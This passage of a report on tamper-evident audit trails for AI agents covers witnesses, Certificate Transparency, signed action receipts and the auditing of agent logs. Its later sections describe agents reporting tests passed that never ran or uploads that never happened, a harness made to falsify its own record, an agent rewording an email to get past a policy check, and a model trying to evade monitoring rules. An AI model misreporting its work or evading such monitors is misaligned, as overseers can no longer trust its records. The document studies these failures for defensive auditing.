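Even frequent checkpoints don't prevent *equivocation*, in which a log keeper shows different histories to different people. Suppose the firm tells its insurer that the agent paid a fraudster, and tells the supplier that it paid the usual account. It keeps a separate log for each story from 4 March onwards. Both logs have valid hashes and are only ever appended to, so neither the insurer nor the supplier notices anything wrong. A timestamping authority would stamp both logs because it doesn't compare the hashes that a client submits.

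The insurer and the supplier can detect the fraud by comparing their checkpoints. Both checkpoints are for a log with four entries and carry the firm's signature, but their roots differ. Crosby and Wallach therefore require clients to pass each new checkpoint to auditors immediately, and auditors to compare what they receive. For this to work, every checkpoint has to reach at least one honest auditor. The keeper could also publish its checkpoints where everyone sees the same ones.

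A witness does this comparison routinely. The log sends it a new checkpoint and a proof that the new version extends the last one the witness saw. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the checkpoint and adds its signature. According to a discussion among the developers of Sigsum, a public logging system, that signature means only that the log has been append-only in the versions this witness has seen. The first signature means even less because the witness has no earlier version to compare. Another witness may have seen a different log.

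Clients can reduce this risk by requiring signatures from several independent witnesses. Suppose there are five witnesses and a checkpoint needs three signatures. Two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness must have signed both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If two signatures were enough, the firm could show one version to two honest witnesses and another to two others.

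With a simple hash chain, a witness can store just the number of records and the latest hash. The developer Brian Kuan plans to offer a witness service for *halo-record*, the recorder in the Help Net Security article. The software writes each of an agent's actions to a hash-chained file, which anyone can check without a key or an account. The file becomes what the package description calls "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit" only once an outside witness holds the latest hash. Until then, the vendor can edit the file and recalculate the chain, as in the invoice example. A witness run by the vendor wouldn't help its customers.

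The hark software handles this more carefully. Its verification command reports the signature and the outside record separately. If there is no outside record, it warns that it has checked only integrity.

### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency applies these methods to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If a certification authority mistakenly issues a criminal a certificate for a domain such as example.com, the criminal can impersonate the site. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe public append-only logs that make such certificates visible. They note that their Merkle tree is essentially the same as Crosby and Wallach's, except in how it handles trees that aren't full.

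A certificate authority submits each new certificate to a log and receives a signed timestamp in return. The website shows this timestamp to visitors' browsers as evidence that the authority submitted the certificate. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later ask the log for an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one is evidence that the log has misbehaved. Logs don't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but the owner of example.com can watch them for certificates it never requested and ask the authority to revoke those.

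The scheme's designers want browsers eventually to reject any certificate that isn't in a log, which would force certificate authorities to submit all of them. A bank could apply a similar rule to agents by refusing any payment instruction that came without proof of a log entry.

The public scrutiny that certificate logs receive is harder to copy. Certificates are public and domain owners want to spot false ones, so many people have a reason to read the logs. The firm's payment log is private, so the supplier can't search it for suspicious entries. Checkpoints can still show that the log hasn't changed, but someone with access has to read the entries.

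Certificate Transparency also hasn't fully solved equivocation, where a log shows different versions to different clients. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and say that clients must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave remedies to other specifications, and witnesses are one remedy.

### What does it cost?

The recorder in Agent Flight Recorder combines most of these techniques. It chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree for each batch of 100, and links the batches by hashing each tree's root with the previous batch's hash. It can then write the latest of these hashes to a public blockchain, which the paper calls anchoring. The table shows the median time and the storage per event, and how many of ten attempted edits and ten forks (rival versions of the log) the checks detected.

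| Setup | Time per event | Storage per event | Edits detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hash chain and Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All of these, with anchoring | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Compared with plain logging, the full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. The paper's abstract gives the system's totals, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as the added amounts. The added time is negligible for an agent, since a single call to a model took 0.9 seconds in one test of hark. Completing a batch takes longer, up to about 30 milliseconds with anchoring, though a production system could send the anchor in the background.

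The hash chain missed one edit because this recorder stores each entry's hash in the next entry, which leaves the last entry unprotected. The Merkle trees fixed that, but their perfect score assumes that the attacker does not alter the trees. An attacker who rebuilds all the hashes creates a fork, and the checks detected no forks without anchoring. The last column is the most relevant one for readers worried about a dishonest log keeper.

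These tests ran on one computer with simulated agent activity. A smaller test with 38 real events from coding agents showed a similar pattern. The researchers didn't build a witness or a timestamping authority for comparison, so the results don't show whether anchoring works better than either.

### What does a public blockchain add?

A public blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. It serves the same purpose as the newspaper in which Bayer and colleagues proposed, in 1992, to print a daily hash as an advertisement. Libraries in many places would keep copies, so anyone could look up the hash without asking the company that had published it.

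The main advantage of a public ledger over an ordinary witness is that the parties don't have to agree in advance on whom to trust. The supplier could compare the firm's log with the ledger even if the two had never agreed on a witness. The anchor would also survive if the firm or its logging provider went out of business.

The supplier still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the firm's recorder. Otherwise, the firm could anchor two versions of the log under two accounts and show each party a different one. Agent Flight Recorder assumes that the operator publishes the correct account separately, for example in a signed document. The first anchor for each batch then counts as the valid one, and a later conflicting anchor is evidence of misconduct. The anchor contains only a hash, so the firm also needs a backup of the log.

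The price depends mainly on the network. At 100 events per batch, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These estimates use computation measured on a test network and assumed fees, so actual prices will vary. At one event per second, someone could rewrite recent entries during the 100 seconds before each batch is anchored.

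A payment agent may be much less active. If it records 20 events a day, a batch of 100 takes five days to fill, which would have left time to alter the entry for invoice 123. The firm could anchor every hour instead of waiting for a full batch. At the assumed fees, this would cost about $20 a year on the cheaper network and about $60,000 on the main one.

Most firms probably don't need a blockchain. Agent Flight Recorder recommends one for parties that haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary, and suggests that a hash chain on storage that prevents overwriting is enough for internal audits. If the parties have already agreed on an auditor, a public log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. In the invoice case, the firm and its supplier could name a witness in their contract and send it a checkpoint after every payment.

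## What does a signed receipt for an agent's action prove?

A valid signature on a receipt proves that someone with the signer's private key signed exactly that text. The text's description of the action is still the signer's claim. The receipt's value as evidence therefore depends on who signed it, when, and how much of the action the signer could observe.

### A receipt for invoice 123

The constructed receipt below combines fields from several current proposals. The hashes and the signature are invented and shortened.

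```
{
  "agent":          "payments-agent",
  "tool":           "bank_transfer",
  "arguments":      {"account": "NEW-7731",
                     "amount_cents": 480000,
                     "invoice": "123"},
  "arguments_hash": "sha256:5c1e...",
  "policy_hash":    "sha256:a09d...",
  "decision":       "allow",
  "outcome":        "success",
  "time":           "2026-03-04T12:00:00Z",
  "previous_hash":  "sha256:77b4...",
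  "key_id":         "firm-proxy-1",
  "signature":      "3fe0..."
}
```

The agent's name in a receipt is whatever the signer wrote. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) treats such names as attribution, not authentication, unless an outside identity system confirms them. The tool and its arguments describe the request. A firm that doesn't want to store the arguments in the receipt can store their hash instead.

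The policy hash identifies the rules in force at the time of the decision. In *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, Farley (2026) computes it by hashing each policy file separately, listing the file names and hashes, and hashing the list. Joining the files before hashing would be ambiguous, because files containing "ab" and "c" would give the same result as files containing "a" and "bc". An outsider needs both the policy files and the method of calculation to check the hash.

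The decision is the result of checking the request against those rules, and the outcome is what happened next. *The Testimony Record* (Clifford, 2026) also keeps the decision and outcome in separate fields, so software can reject a record that marks an action as both refused and executed. The time comes from the signer's clock. The previous hash links the receipt to the one before it, as in the hash chain for the invoice log.

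### Why the text needs one fixed form

The receipt is in JSON, a common text format for data. Programs can write the same JSON data in different ways:

```
{"amount_cents":480000,"invoice":"123"}
{ "invoice": "123", "amount_cents": 480000.0 }
```

Most programs would read the same amount and invoice number from both lines, but the bytes differ, so a signature on the first line fails on the second. RFC 8785 defines one fixed ("canonical") form for JSON, with sorted field names, no optional spaces and only one way to write each number. Both lines above become the first line. The signer converts the data before signing it, and the checker repeats the conversion.

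A genuine receipt can still fail verification if programs write the same data slightly differently. Clifford warns that programs differ on when to write very large or very small numbers with an exponent, and bans such numbers from the text to be hashed. Sahu recommends whole numbers in a stated unit, which is why the receipt above gives the amount in cents. Sahu's format also differs from RFC 8785 by keeping the outer fields in a fixed order that isn't alphabetical.

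One section of the April 2026 version of Farley's format told developers to sign the canonical text, while another told them to sign a hash of it. Software that followed one instruction would have rejected receipts from software that followed the other. The August version requires signing the canonical text.

### What a valid signature establishes

To check a receipt, an auditor puts the text into its canonical form, checks the signature with the public key, and confirms that the key belongs to the expected signer. The last step requires a source other than the receipt, because anyone can generate a key pair, write "payments-agent" in the agent field and sign the result. This fake would pass the signature check. According to Sahu, someone who skips the last step "verifies only that an adversary is internally consistent".

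If all three steps succeed, the auditor knows that the holder of this key signed these bytes, but not whether the payment was made. Sahu acknowledges that anyone who obtains the key, or runs code with the signer's privileges, can produce valid receipts for events that never happened.

The same limit applies when a receipt names another organisation. Suppose the firm's receipt includes a statement that the supplier's bank confirmed the new account. Farley accepts this as independent evidence only if the bank itself signed the statement and the auditor got the bank's public key from somewhere other than the receipt. The auditor also needs to know that the firm doesn't control that key, because otherwise the firm could have signed the statement with another of its keys. Even then, the bank has confirmed only the account. It may know nothing about this payment, and the firm could attach the same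 confirmation to many receipts.

### Who signs, and what follows

A payment starts as a request from the agent. A person or system may approve it, the bank executes it, and the intended effect is that the supplier receives the money. The table shows which of these a receipt can provide evidence for, depending on who signed it.

| Signer | Request | Approval | Execution | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
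| Agent or its harness | Yes | No | Only the agent's claim | No |
| Proxy between agent and bank | Yes, as it reached the proxy | Yes, under the proxy's rules | Only the response that the proxy saw | No |
| Bank | Yes, as it reached the bank | No approval by the firm | Yes, according to the bank | No |
| Agent and bank | Yes, according to both | No approval by the firm | Yes, according to the bank | No |

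Signet, an open-source tool from Prismer-AI, can sign each tool call on the agent's side, add the receipt to a local log and forward the call. According to its documentation, a receipt proves that an agent's key "signed intent to call tool Y with params Z at time T". The documentation also says that Signet does not prove that the server executed the action or that the named owner controls the key. An earlier version said that Signet did not prove that the server had even received the call.

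In the invoice case, the harness could sign the payment request and then lose its connection to the bank. The receipt would be valid even though no money had moved. Signet's documentation is useful in stating this limit clearly, but two of its other claims go too far. It says that Signet "proves what happened", but a receipt proves only signed intent. The "time T" in its list is only the time on the signer's clock.

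A proxy can show approval because it sits between the agent and the tool and can block a call. Farley designed his receipts for such proxies, particularly for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. His format records whether the proxy allowed the call, denied it, rate-limited it or held it for human approval.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) recommends a recorder separate from the agent for all but the two lowest levels of trust, arguing that such a recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. That's reasonable if the worry is a faulty agent, but less convincing in a dispute between the firm and its supplier, because the firm still controls any recording proxy it runs.

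The tool's server is better placed to report whether an action was carried out. In Figuera's design, described earlier, the bank would sign the receipt. Signet lets the server add its signature to the agent's receipt and record the action as executed, failed, rejected or awaiting approval. Having both signatures makes it hard for the firm to claim later that it sent a different account number, or for the bank to claim that it received one.

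Two signatures on a receipt don't always come from two parties, though. Signet's proxy can produce two-sided receipts without any change to the server's software, so the second signature comes from a key the proxy holds. The firm could run this setup without the bank signing anything. *Compliance Receipts Profile* (Gomes Marques, 2026) addresses a related problem with a field intended to show that two agents have the same bytes, even if an attacker controls the software between them.

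None of these receipts shows that the supplier was paid. The bank can truthfully sign that it sent €4,800 to the account in the instruction without knowing that the account belongs to a fraudster. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) separates three claims that an earlier version combined under "real-world outcome": that a named person authorised this exact action beforehand, that another system reported success, and that the intended effect occurred. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true. For payments, Toraman has published a companion proposal for checking the effect against a public ledger. Ordinary bank transfers aren't recorded on one, so the firm would need the supplier's bank records.

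### Mandato, a proxy that enforces signed permissions

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a proxy for MCP that lets an agent do only what someone has authorised in a signed document, called a mandate. A mandate names the agent and the person or organisation it acts for, lists the tools it may use, and sets an expiry date. For each tool, it can restrict the arguments and set limits, such as a maximum total payment. It also specifies whether the tool may run automatically, needs human confirmation, or is forbidden.

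The proxy permits a call that meets every condition and may run automatically. If a call meets every condition but needs confirmation, the proxy refers it to a person. It denies all other calls. The proxy doesn't use a language model to decide, so an attacker can't get an exception with persuasive text.

The result is only as good as the mandate. If the firm's mandate allowed automatic payments of up to €5,000, the proxy would permit the €4,800 payment to the fraudster and correctly record it as authorised. If the mandate also limited payments to a list of known accounts, the proxy would deny the payment unless somebody had already added the new account.

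For each decision, the log records the call, the exact version of the mandate and the result of each condition, so an auditor could see which rule let the payment through. Sensitive arguments are stored as hashes. If someone approves a denied action afterwards, the proxy adds a new signed record and leaves the old one unchanged, so nobody can mistake late approval for prior approval.

The tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, which should stop the agent from bypassing it. Racioppi acknowledges that the proxy's operator could still suppress a record before the next outside timestamp. Mandato is still unfinished, and the paper contains a test plan but no measurements, so it isn't known how well the design works.

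### Receipts before and after the action

A receipt created before the payment can show that the proxy authorised it, but not that the payment followed. If the receipt is created afterwards, it can record the result but doesn't establish that anyone checked the rules first.

Sharif therefore requires each record to state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. If EU law classes the system as high-risk, a payment needs a record before it and should have another after it that identifies the first. Both records can contain the outcome "success", so readers have to check the timing field to know whether it means that the agent had permission to make the payment or that the payment went through.

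The timing field is also a claim by the recorder. The firm could write the "before" record at 12:05, five minutes after the payment. An outside timestamp can help if it predates the payment. If a timestamping authority stamped the approval at 11:59 and the bank executed the payment at 12:00, the approval came first. A stamp from 12:05 would leave the question open, because the firm may have approved the payment in time but requested the stamp late.

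When Signet signs a call depends on how the firm installs it. Its wrapper for MCP signs a call before forwarding it, while its plugin for the coding agent Claude Code signs after the tool has run. The basic receipt has no field that shows whether it was signed before or after the tool ran. When Signet checks a policy directly before signing, a denied action produces no receipt, although its proxy does log denials.

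Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, moves the first signature even earlier. Before the agent starts, the user signs the scope and time window of its authority, along with a hash of the operator's instructions, and the signed record goes into an append-only log. The signature shows what the user allowed, but checking whether the agent stayed within those limits requires records of its actions.

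### When only the hash remains

Many formats keep arguments out of receipts because auditors and other outsiders may hold copies for years. Sharif allows only hashes and tells firms that need the originals to store them in a separate system. If a firm deletes a payment instruction from that system, the receipt alone can't show where the money was meant to go.

The auditor can sometimes recover the answer by guessing. Suppose everyone agrees that the payment was €4,800 for invoice 123, and the only question is whether it went to the old or the new account. The auditor can write out the arguments with each account number, hash both versions and see which hash matches the one in the receipt. This requires knowing every other argument exactly. If the instruction also contained a random transaction number that nobody kept, neither version would match.

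Plain hashes also hide information poorly, because someone can guess the original value. A ten-digit account number has only ten billion possible values, and an ordinary computer could try them all in less than a day. Farley offers an optional mode that adds at least 16 random bytes, called a salt, to each value before hashing. Nobody without the salt could then guess the account number. The firm would have to keep the salt, because an auditor couldn't check the hash without it, even with the original value.

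Some receipts don't cover the arguments. Signet normally stores both the arguments and their hash, but its connector for OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can sign only the tool's name because the SDK doesn't give it the arguments. For invoice 123, the receipt would show a call to `bank_transfer` but not the account or amount.

### The IETF drafts

Most of these formats are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless the author replaces it. Individual drafts carry no endorsement from the IETF. Sharif and Toraman label theirs "Standards Track", which is the status they hope to reach. The IETF's status page for Toraman's draft lists no responsible area director yet, the official who would oversee its progress.

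The drafts change quickly, so the table gives the version and month of each.

| Draft | Signature | Link to previous record | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu, version 00, August 2026 | Required | Required | Whether the action succeeded; anyone with the signer's public key can check it offline |
| Sharif, version 01, August 2026 | Optional | Required | When the recorder wrote the record; arguments only as hashes |
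| Farley, version 03, August 2026 | Required | Optional | The policy decision; no raw arguments |
| Toraman, version 01, August 2026 | Required | Required | The action, the class of person or system behind it, and the verdict |
| Clifford, version 01, September 2026 | One of several options at the highest level | Not required | From the third of four levels, a named human must approve any high-risk action that goes ahead |
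| Nelson, version 10, June 2026 | Required from the user | Uses an append-only log | The user signs before the agent starts |
| Gomes Marques, version 04, May 2026 | Required | Required | At least one outside timestamp |

Sahu doesn't require an outside party, because some users work on networks with no outside connection. As a result, someone can remove the latest receipts without leaving a trace in the rest. Gomes Marques does require an outside party, and the timestamp in that design would be more useful to the supplier in the invoice case, because the supplier has no reason to trust the firm's clock.

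A record can meet a draft's requirements and still be false. Clifford divides the checks on a record into two kinds. A reader can verify some from the record alone, such as whether a hash matches the entries it covers. For others, such as whether an approver's name came from a real login, the reader has to trust the system that wrote the record. Clifford recommends that software report how many checks of each kind a record passed.

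### Where SCITT fits

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), the work by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues mentioned earlier, is an architecture for registering signed statements in a log run by a separate service. The IETF published it as RFC 9943 in June 2026, so it has firmer standing than the drafts in the table.

Toraman describes how a firm could use SCITT to register an agent's receipt. The firm wraps the receipt in a standard signed envelope and submits it to the service. The service checks the envelope against its registration policy, adds it to its log and returns a signed proof of registration. In SCITT, this proof is also called a "receipt", so the firm has two receipts, its own for the payment and the service's for the log entry.

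If the firm had registered its receipt on 4 March and given the supplier both documents, replacing the receipt on 20 March would be hard. The firm could register a second version with a different account number, but both versions would be in the log for somebody to find, though the log wouldn't show which one was true.

Registration alone also doesn't prevent equivocation, and Toraman's draft doesn't specify the consistency proofs and monitoring that would detect it. His software doesn't yet produce all the information a SCITT statement requires.

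## Is a verified log complete and true?

A log that passes every cryptographic check can still be incomplete or false. To find out whether an agent followed a policy, an auditor has to compare its log with a record that neither the agent nor its operator wrote.

### What a claim has to specify

"A person approves every payment" sounds easy to check, but it doesn't say which payments it covers, over what period, or what counts as approval. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone reads the records:

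- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

Similarly, before financial auditors accept a job, they ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence.

In the invoice case, the firm could claim that a signed-in person approved each of the agent's March supplier payments in advance, and that each approval named the amount and the account. The records would be the harness's log, the approval system's record and the bank's transfer record.

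Zhao's rule allows three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that a payment broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records include every payment in scope, and all of those payments complied. In all other cases it is *undecidable*, and the auditor should name the missing record.

### Two histories, one log

Suppose the agent made two payments in March, both with approval, and the harness logged both. Now suppose it also made a third payment, without approval, that the harness did not log. The claim that every March payment was approved is true in the first case and false in the second, but the log is the same in both, including its hashes and signatures.

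A rule that reads only the log L returns a verdict V(L). Both histories have the same log, so the rule must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third payment, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't. Zhao calls a rule sound if it never wrongly returns either of these verdicts, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable" here.

This is Zhao's lemma, and it applies to more than this log. Whatever the log contains, the agent could also have made an unapproved payment that the harness didn't record. So no sound rule that uses only the operator's records can return "supported". Better cryptography doesn't change this, and neither does a witness, because its checkpoints cover only the entries that the harness submitted.

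Showing a violation is much easier than showing compliance. If the bank confirms that the agent made a payment, and a complete approval record contains no approval for it, those two records contradict the claim of compliance even if half of the other records are missing. Showing compliance requires evidence about every payment. A firm that followed its policy perfectly but kept only its own log cannot prove that it did.

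### What the proof assumes

Zhao's model divides the writers of records into the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, and independent writers such as a bank or a mail gateway. It makes these assumptions:

- The audited party may leave out actions, but never records an action that it didn't take.
- Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records.
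- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

Real systems can violate all of these. For example, a thief with a manager's password can approve payments. The harness described earlier, which Dai and colleagues made to falsify its own record, did invent something when it added a sentence reporting a test run that never happened.

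If log entries can be invented, more histories fit the same records, so a sound rule can give a definite verdict in fewer cases. Some findings of violation also become weaker. For example, if a bank login is shared, the agent's own log entry may be the only evidence that the agent made a payment, and that evidence is weaker if the entry could have been invented.

The lemma also matters less if something outside the harness prevents omissions. If the bank refused every payment that came without proof of a log entry, the harness couldn't make a payment without logging it. But the auditor would then be relying on the bank as well as the log.

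### The external-email case

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with a hypothetical firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its policy requires a prior *grant*. This is a permission that a signed-in person approves and a separate authorization server issues and records. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash.

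The auditable version of the claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Three records could settle it: the agent's log, the server's record of grants, and the log of the mail gateway that all external email must pass through.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings allow email to any domain and include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
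| For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and the attachment | This email complied |
| The gateway delivered a second email. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface, but the complete grant record has no matching grant | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| For a third email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's records for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
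| The gateway shows a fourth email from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three | Undecidable for this email |

The surviving records contain no grant for the third email, but there may have been one in the hour of records that the firm lost, so reporting the email as a violation would be a mistake. Zhao suggests reporting the lost records as a separate record-keeping failure.

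A signed log can't reveal events like the fourth email. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell whether the agent was responsible.

The case is a teaching example, and Zhao hasn't tested the method on real records. To do so, researchers would plant known violations, remove some of the evidence, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict.

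### Why a confirmation is not an authorization

The second email fails even though somebody apparently clicked "confirm". The agent's own interface recorded the click, so the only evidence for it comes from the party under audit. The entry gives a user account and a time but doesn't show what was on the screen, and faulty or hijacked software could have written it without any click. Zhao quotes an IETF working-group draft on agent identity, which states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant.

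A grant is better evidence because a separate system issues it and it covers specific arguments, such as the amount and the account. Suppose a manager approved "pay invoice 123" on 1 March, and the agent stored the new account details on 2 March. The approval is genuine, but the manager never agreed to the new account. An approval for "€4,800 to account NEW-7731 for invoice 123" would show that the manager had agreed to it.

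The same draft lists minimum fields for an audit log. They include the action the agent requested, but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A payment log could therefore meet this minimum and still omit the account number.

Even a precise grant doesn't show what the approver understood. A manager who approves fifty payments a day may stop reading them, and Zhao warns that approving each action separately may make people trust the system too readily. One grant can instead list several documents or payments, so the approver makes fewer, and perhaps more careful, decisions. An auditor can still check each payment against the list.

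### Complete logs with missing fields

A log can include every action and still lack the information needed to check whether the agent followed a policy. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a certain field, and none of the relevant entries contains it, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied. Logging more events without that field doesn't help. If the harness recorded a thousand calls to `bank_transfer` without account numbers, an auditor couldn't check any of them against a list of approved accounts.

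A log may also omit events surrounding the action. In one of their examples, an agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the text, tries again, and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that went out, the auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them.

Their framework consists of five questions about a record: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied, who was responsible, and whether the record is protected against changes. An agent's record could reach the top of the four-level integrity scale described earlier, with every entry signed, and still fail on the other four questions.

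Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card to make such gaps visible. Developers use it to answer these questions about their own system and to explain what happens when logs are missing. For missing logs, Nian and colleagues offer a partial solution, a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the model writes it. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of the text to the right agent without any log. The signal can't show whether anyone followed a policy, so it can't replace the missing entries.

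Better records need not slow an agent down much. Aegis, a program from the same group, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the call and the decision. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. All of this evidence comes from the group's own tools, and the group has not yet fully audited a working system.

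### Do current agents keep a record that outsiders can check?

Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for coding, and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three keep an append-only log, but the harness writes it. One of these adds a checksum, which the harness also calculates. The other thirteen keep no such log.

Language models examined the sixteen frameworks by reading their source code, and had to quote the file and line behind every verdict. A model from another company repeated the work, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, and also found no framework that qualified. People checked the models' verdicts only on other properties, so no human has confirmed this result. All sixteen frameworks have public source code, and closed products such as Claude Code may do better or worse.

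Records with only one writer can be incomplete even when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, tells the model to send a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, and 19 of the runs had at least one missing call. Most of the missing calls came from replies with several calls, and most of the rest contained an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept.

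The refused calls never ran, so the gaps hid only attempts. Those could still matter to an auditor who wants to know whether an agent tried to pay an unapproved account. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

An auditor with a single record can only read it and look for signs that something is wrong. Dai and colleagues tested how well this works on 115 records of coding runs. They copied each record and removed, changed or added one item, such as a model's message or the output of a test. Three language models and a panel of twenty people then judged whether each record had been altered.

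| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Unaltered records judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the genuine records. If one record in ten were altered, fewer than one in five of Gemini's flags would be correct, compared with about half of Claude's.

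These figures apply to careful alterations. The researchers repaired their editing script five times, until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. Readers would presumably catch clumsier changes more often.

Omissions are particularly hard to notice. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records in which the harness had left out a reply, and 5 of 13 accurate ones. DeepSeek doubted the accurate records more often than the incomplete ones. Both did better with the invented sentence about a test run, which Claude doubted in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

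The three models correctly named the software fault behind a task in 74–91% of runs when they had the record, and in 17% or less when they had only the final code. They were much worse at judging the quality of their evidence, which all three overrated. Claude classed 87% of the passages it cited as resting on more than the agent's word, but only 69% did under the researchers' rules. For Gemini the figures were 96% and 41%, and for DeepSeek 94% and 48%.

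Treating an agent's account of its work as confirmation that the work was done is risky. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares such accounts with the logs of the same sessions. One agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported uploading its changes to a shared repository, but the log contains no upload command.

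### A second writer

Dai and colleagues' solution is a *second writer*, a separate program that records the same run from outside the harness. A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, and an outside program can observe both. The second writer uses a proxy between the harness and the model to store every request and reply, and a monitor in the surrounding system to log every program that starts and every file that changes. The entries go into a hash-chained ledger that the harness can't edit.

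Another program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. An item missing from the record is an omission, and an item found only in the record is an invention or a changed entry. The invented sentence had no counterpart in the ledger, which ended with the model's last reply.

Each harness stores its record in its own format, so each format needs a short rule for dividing the file into items. Most also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds to the record but doesn't send to the model. The exemptions depend on an item's position, not its wording, because an attacker could copy exempt wording.

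*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement. It records the agent's messages to its tools, its shell commands and its changes to files, then scores how well these records agree with the agent's account on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison can confirm which tools the agent called and with what inputs, but not the agent's stated reasons for calling them.

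### How well the comparison worked

The table covers the main tests, from the easiest to those that most resemble an auditor's work.

| Test | False or altered records reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harness falsifies its own record during the run | 28 of 28 | None of 28 |
| Records on which the researchers developed the rules, with the originals available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
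| New records from a second model, read one at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 at first, 1 of 115 after further exemptions |
| New records from a third model, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | None of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with the third model, under the same rules | 52 of 56 | None of 56 |

The 109 detections consisted of 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 changed items and 38 of 43 additions. Some of the missed additions were copies of text already in the ledger, and others were in parts of the record that the rules don't check.

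The 37 false alarms show what can happen before a harness's exemptions are complete. Most had the same harmless cause. When a run ends, the output of the last tool call stays in the harness's record but never goes back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic doesn't contain it. The researchers had exempted this output in advance for one harness but extended the exemption to two others only after seeing the results, so the single remaining false alarm is not a fair measure of the error rate.

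So they fixed every rule in advance for the third model. None of the 84 records was wrongly flagged, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 4%, if the records count as independent. The checks correctly reported missing items in 15 of those records, where SWE-agent had dropped the tool calls.

However, the exemptions in this test came from earlier runs of the same harnesses, so the result shows that the rules work with a new model but not that they work with an unfamiliar harness. A firm that adopts the method for its own harness should expect false alarms and manual checking at first. It would also need storage for a ledger slightly larger than the records themselves.

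Dai and colleagues also tested the checks against a model that knew the rules and tried to evade them. The test exposed a gap, which they then fixed.

### Who checks the second writer?

Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it, so the researchers compared it with copies they didn't control. They retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the checks gave the same results with either version.

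This outside copy won't always be available. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned only 72% and 74% of the calls, though all of these matched. Without such a copy, an auditor has to trust that the operator hasn't altered the ledger.

### What the second writer can miss

A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers made a harness replace the output of any failed test with a passing result before either the model or the record received it. The ledger's model traffic therefore contained the false result too. But the monitor had also logged the *exit code*, the number a program returns when it ends to signal success or failure. Using this code, the monitor detected the false result in all 11 runs where the test had failed, and it raised no alarm in 14 honest runs.

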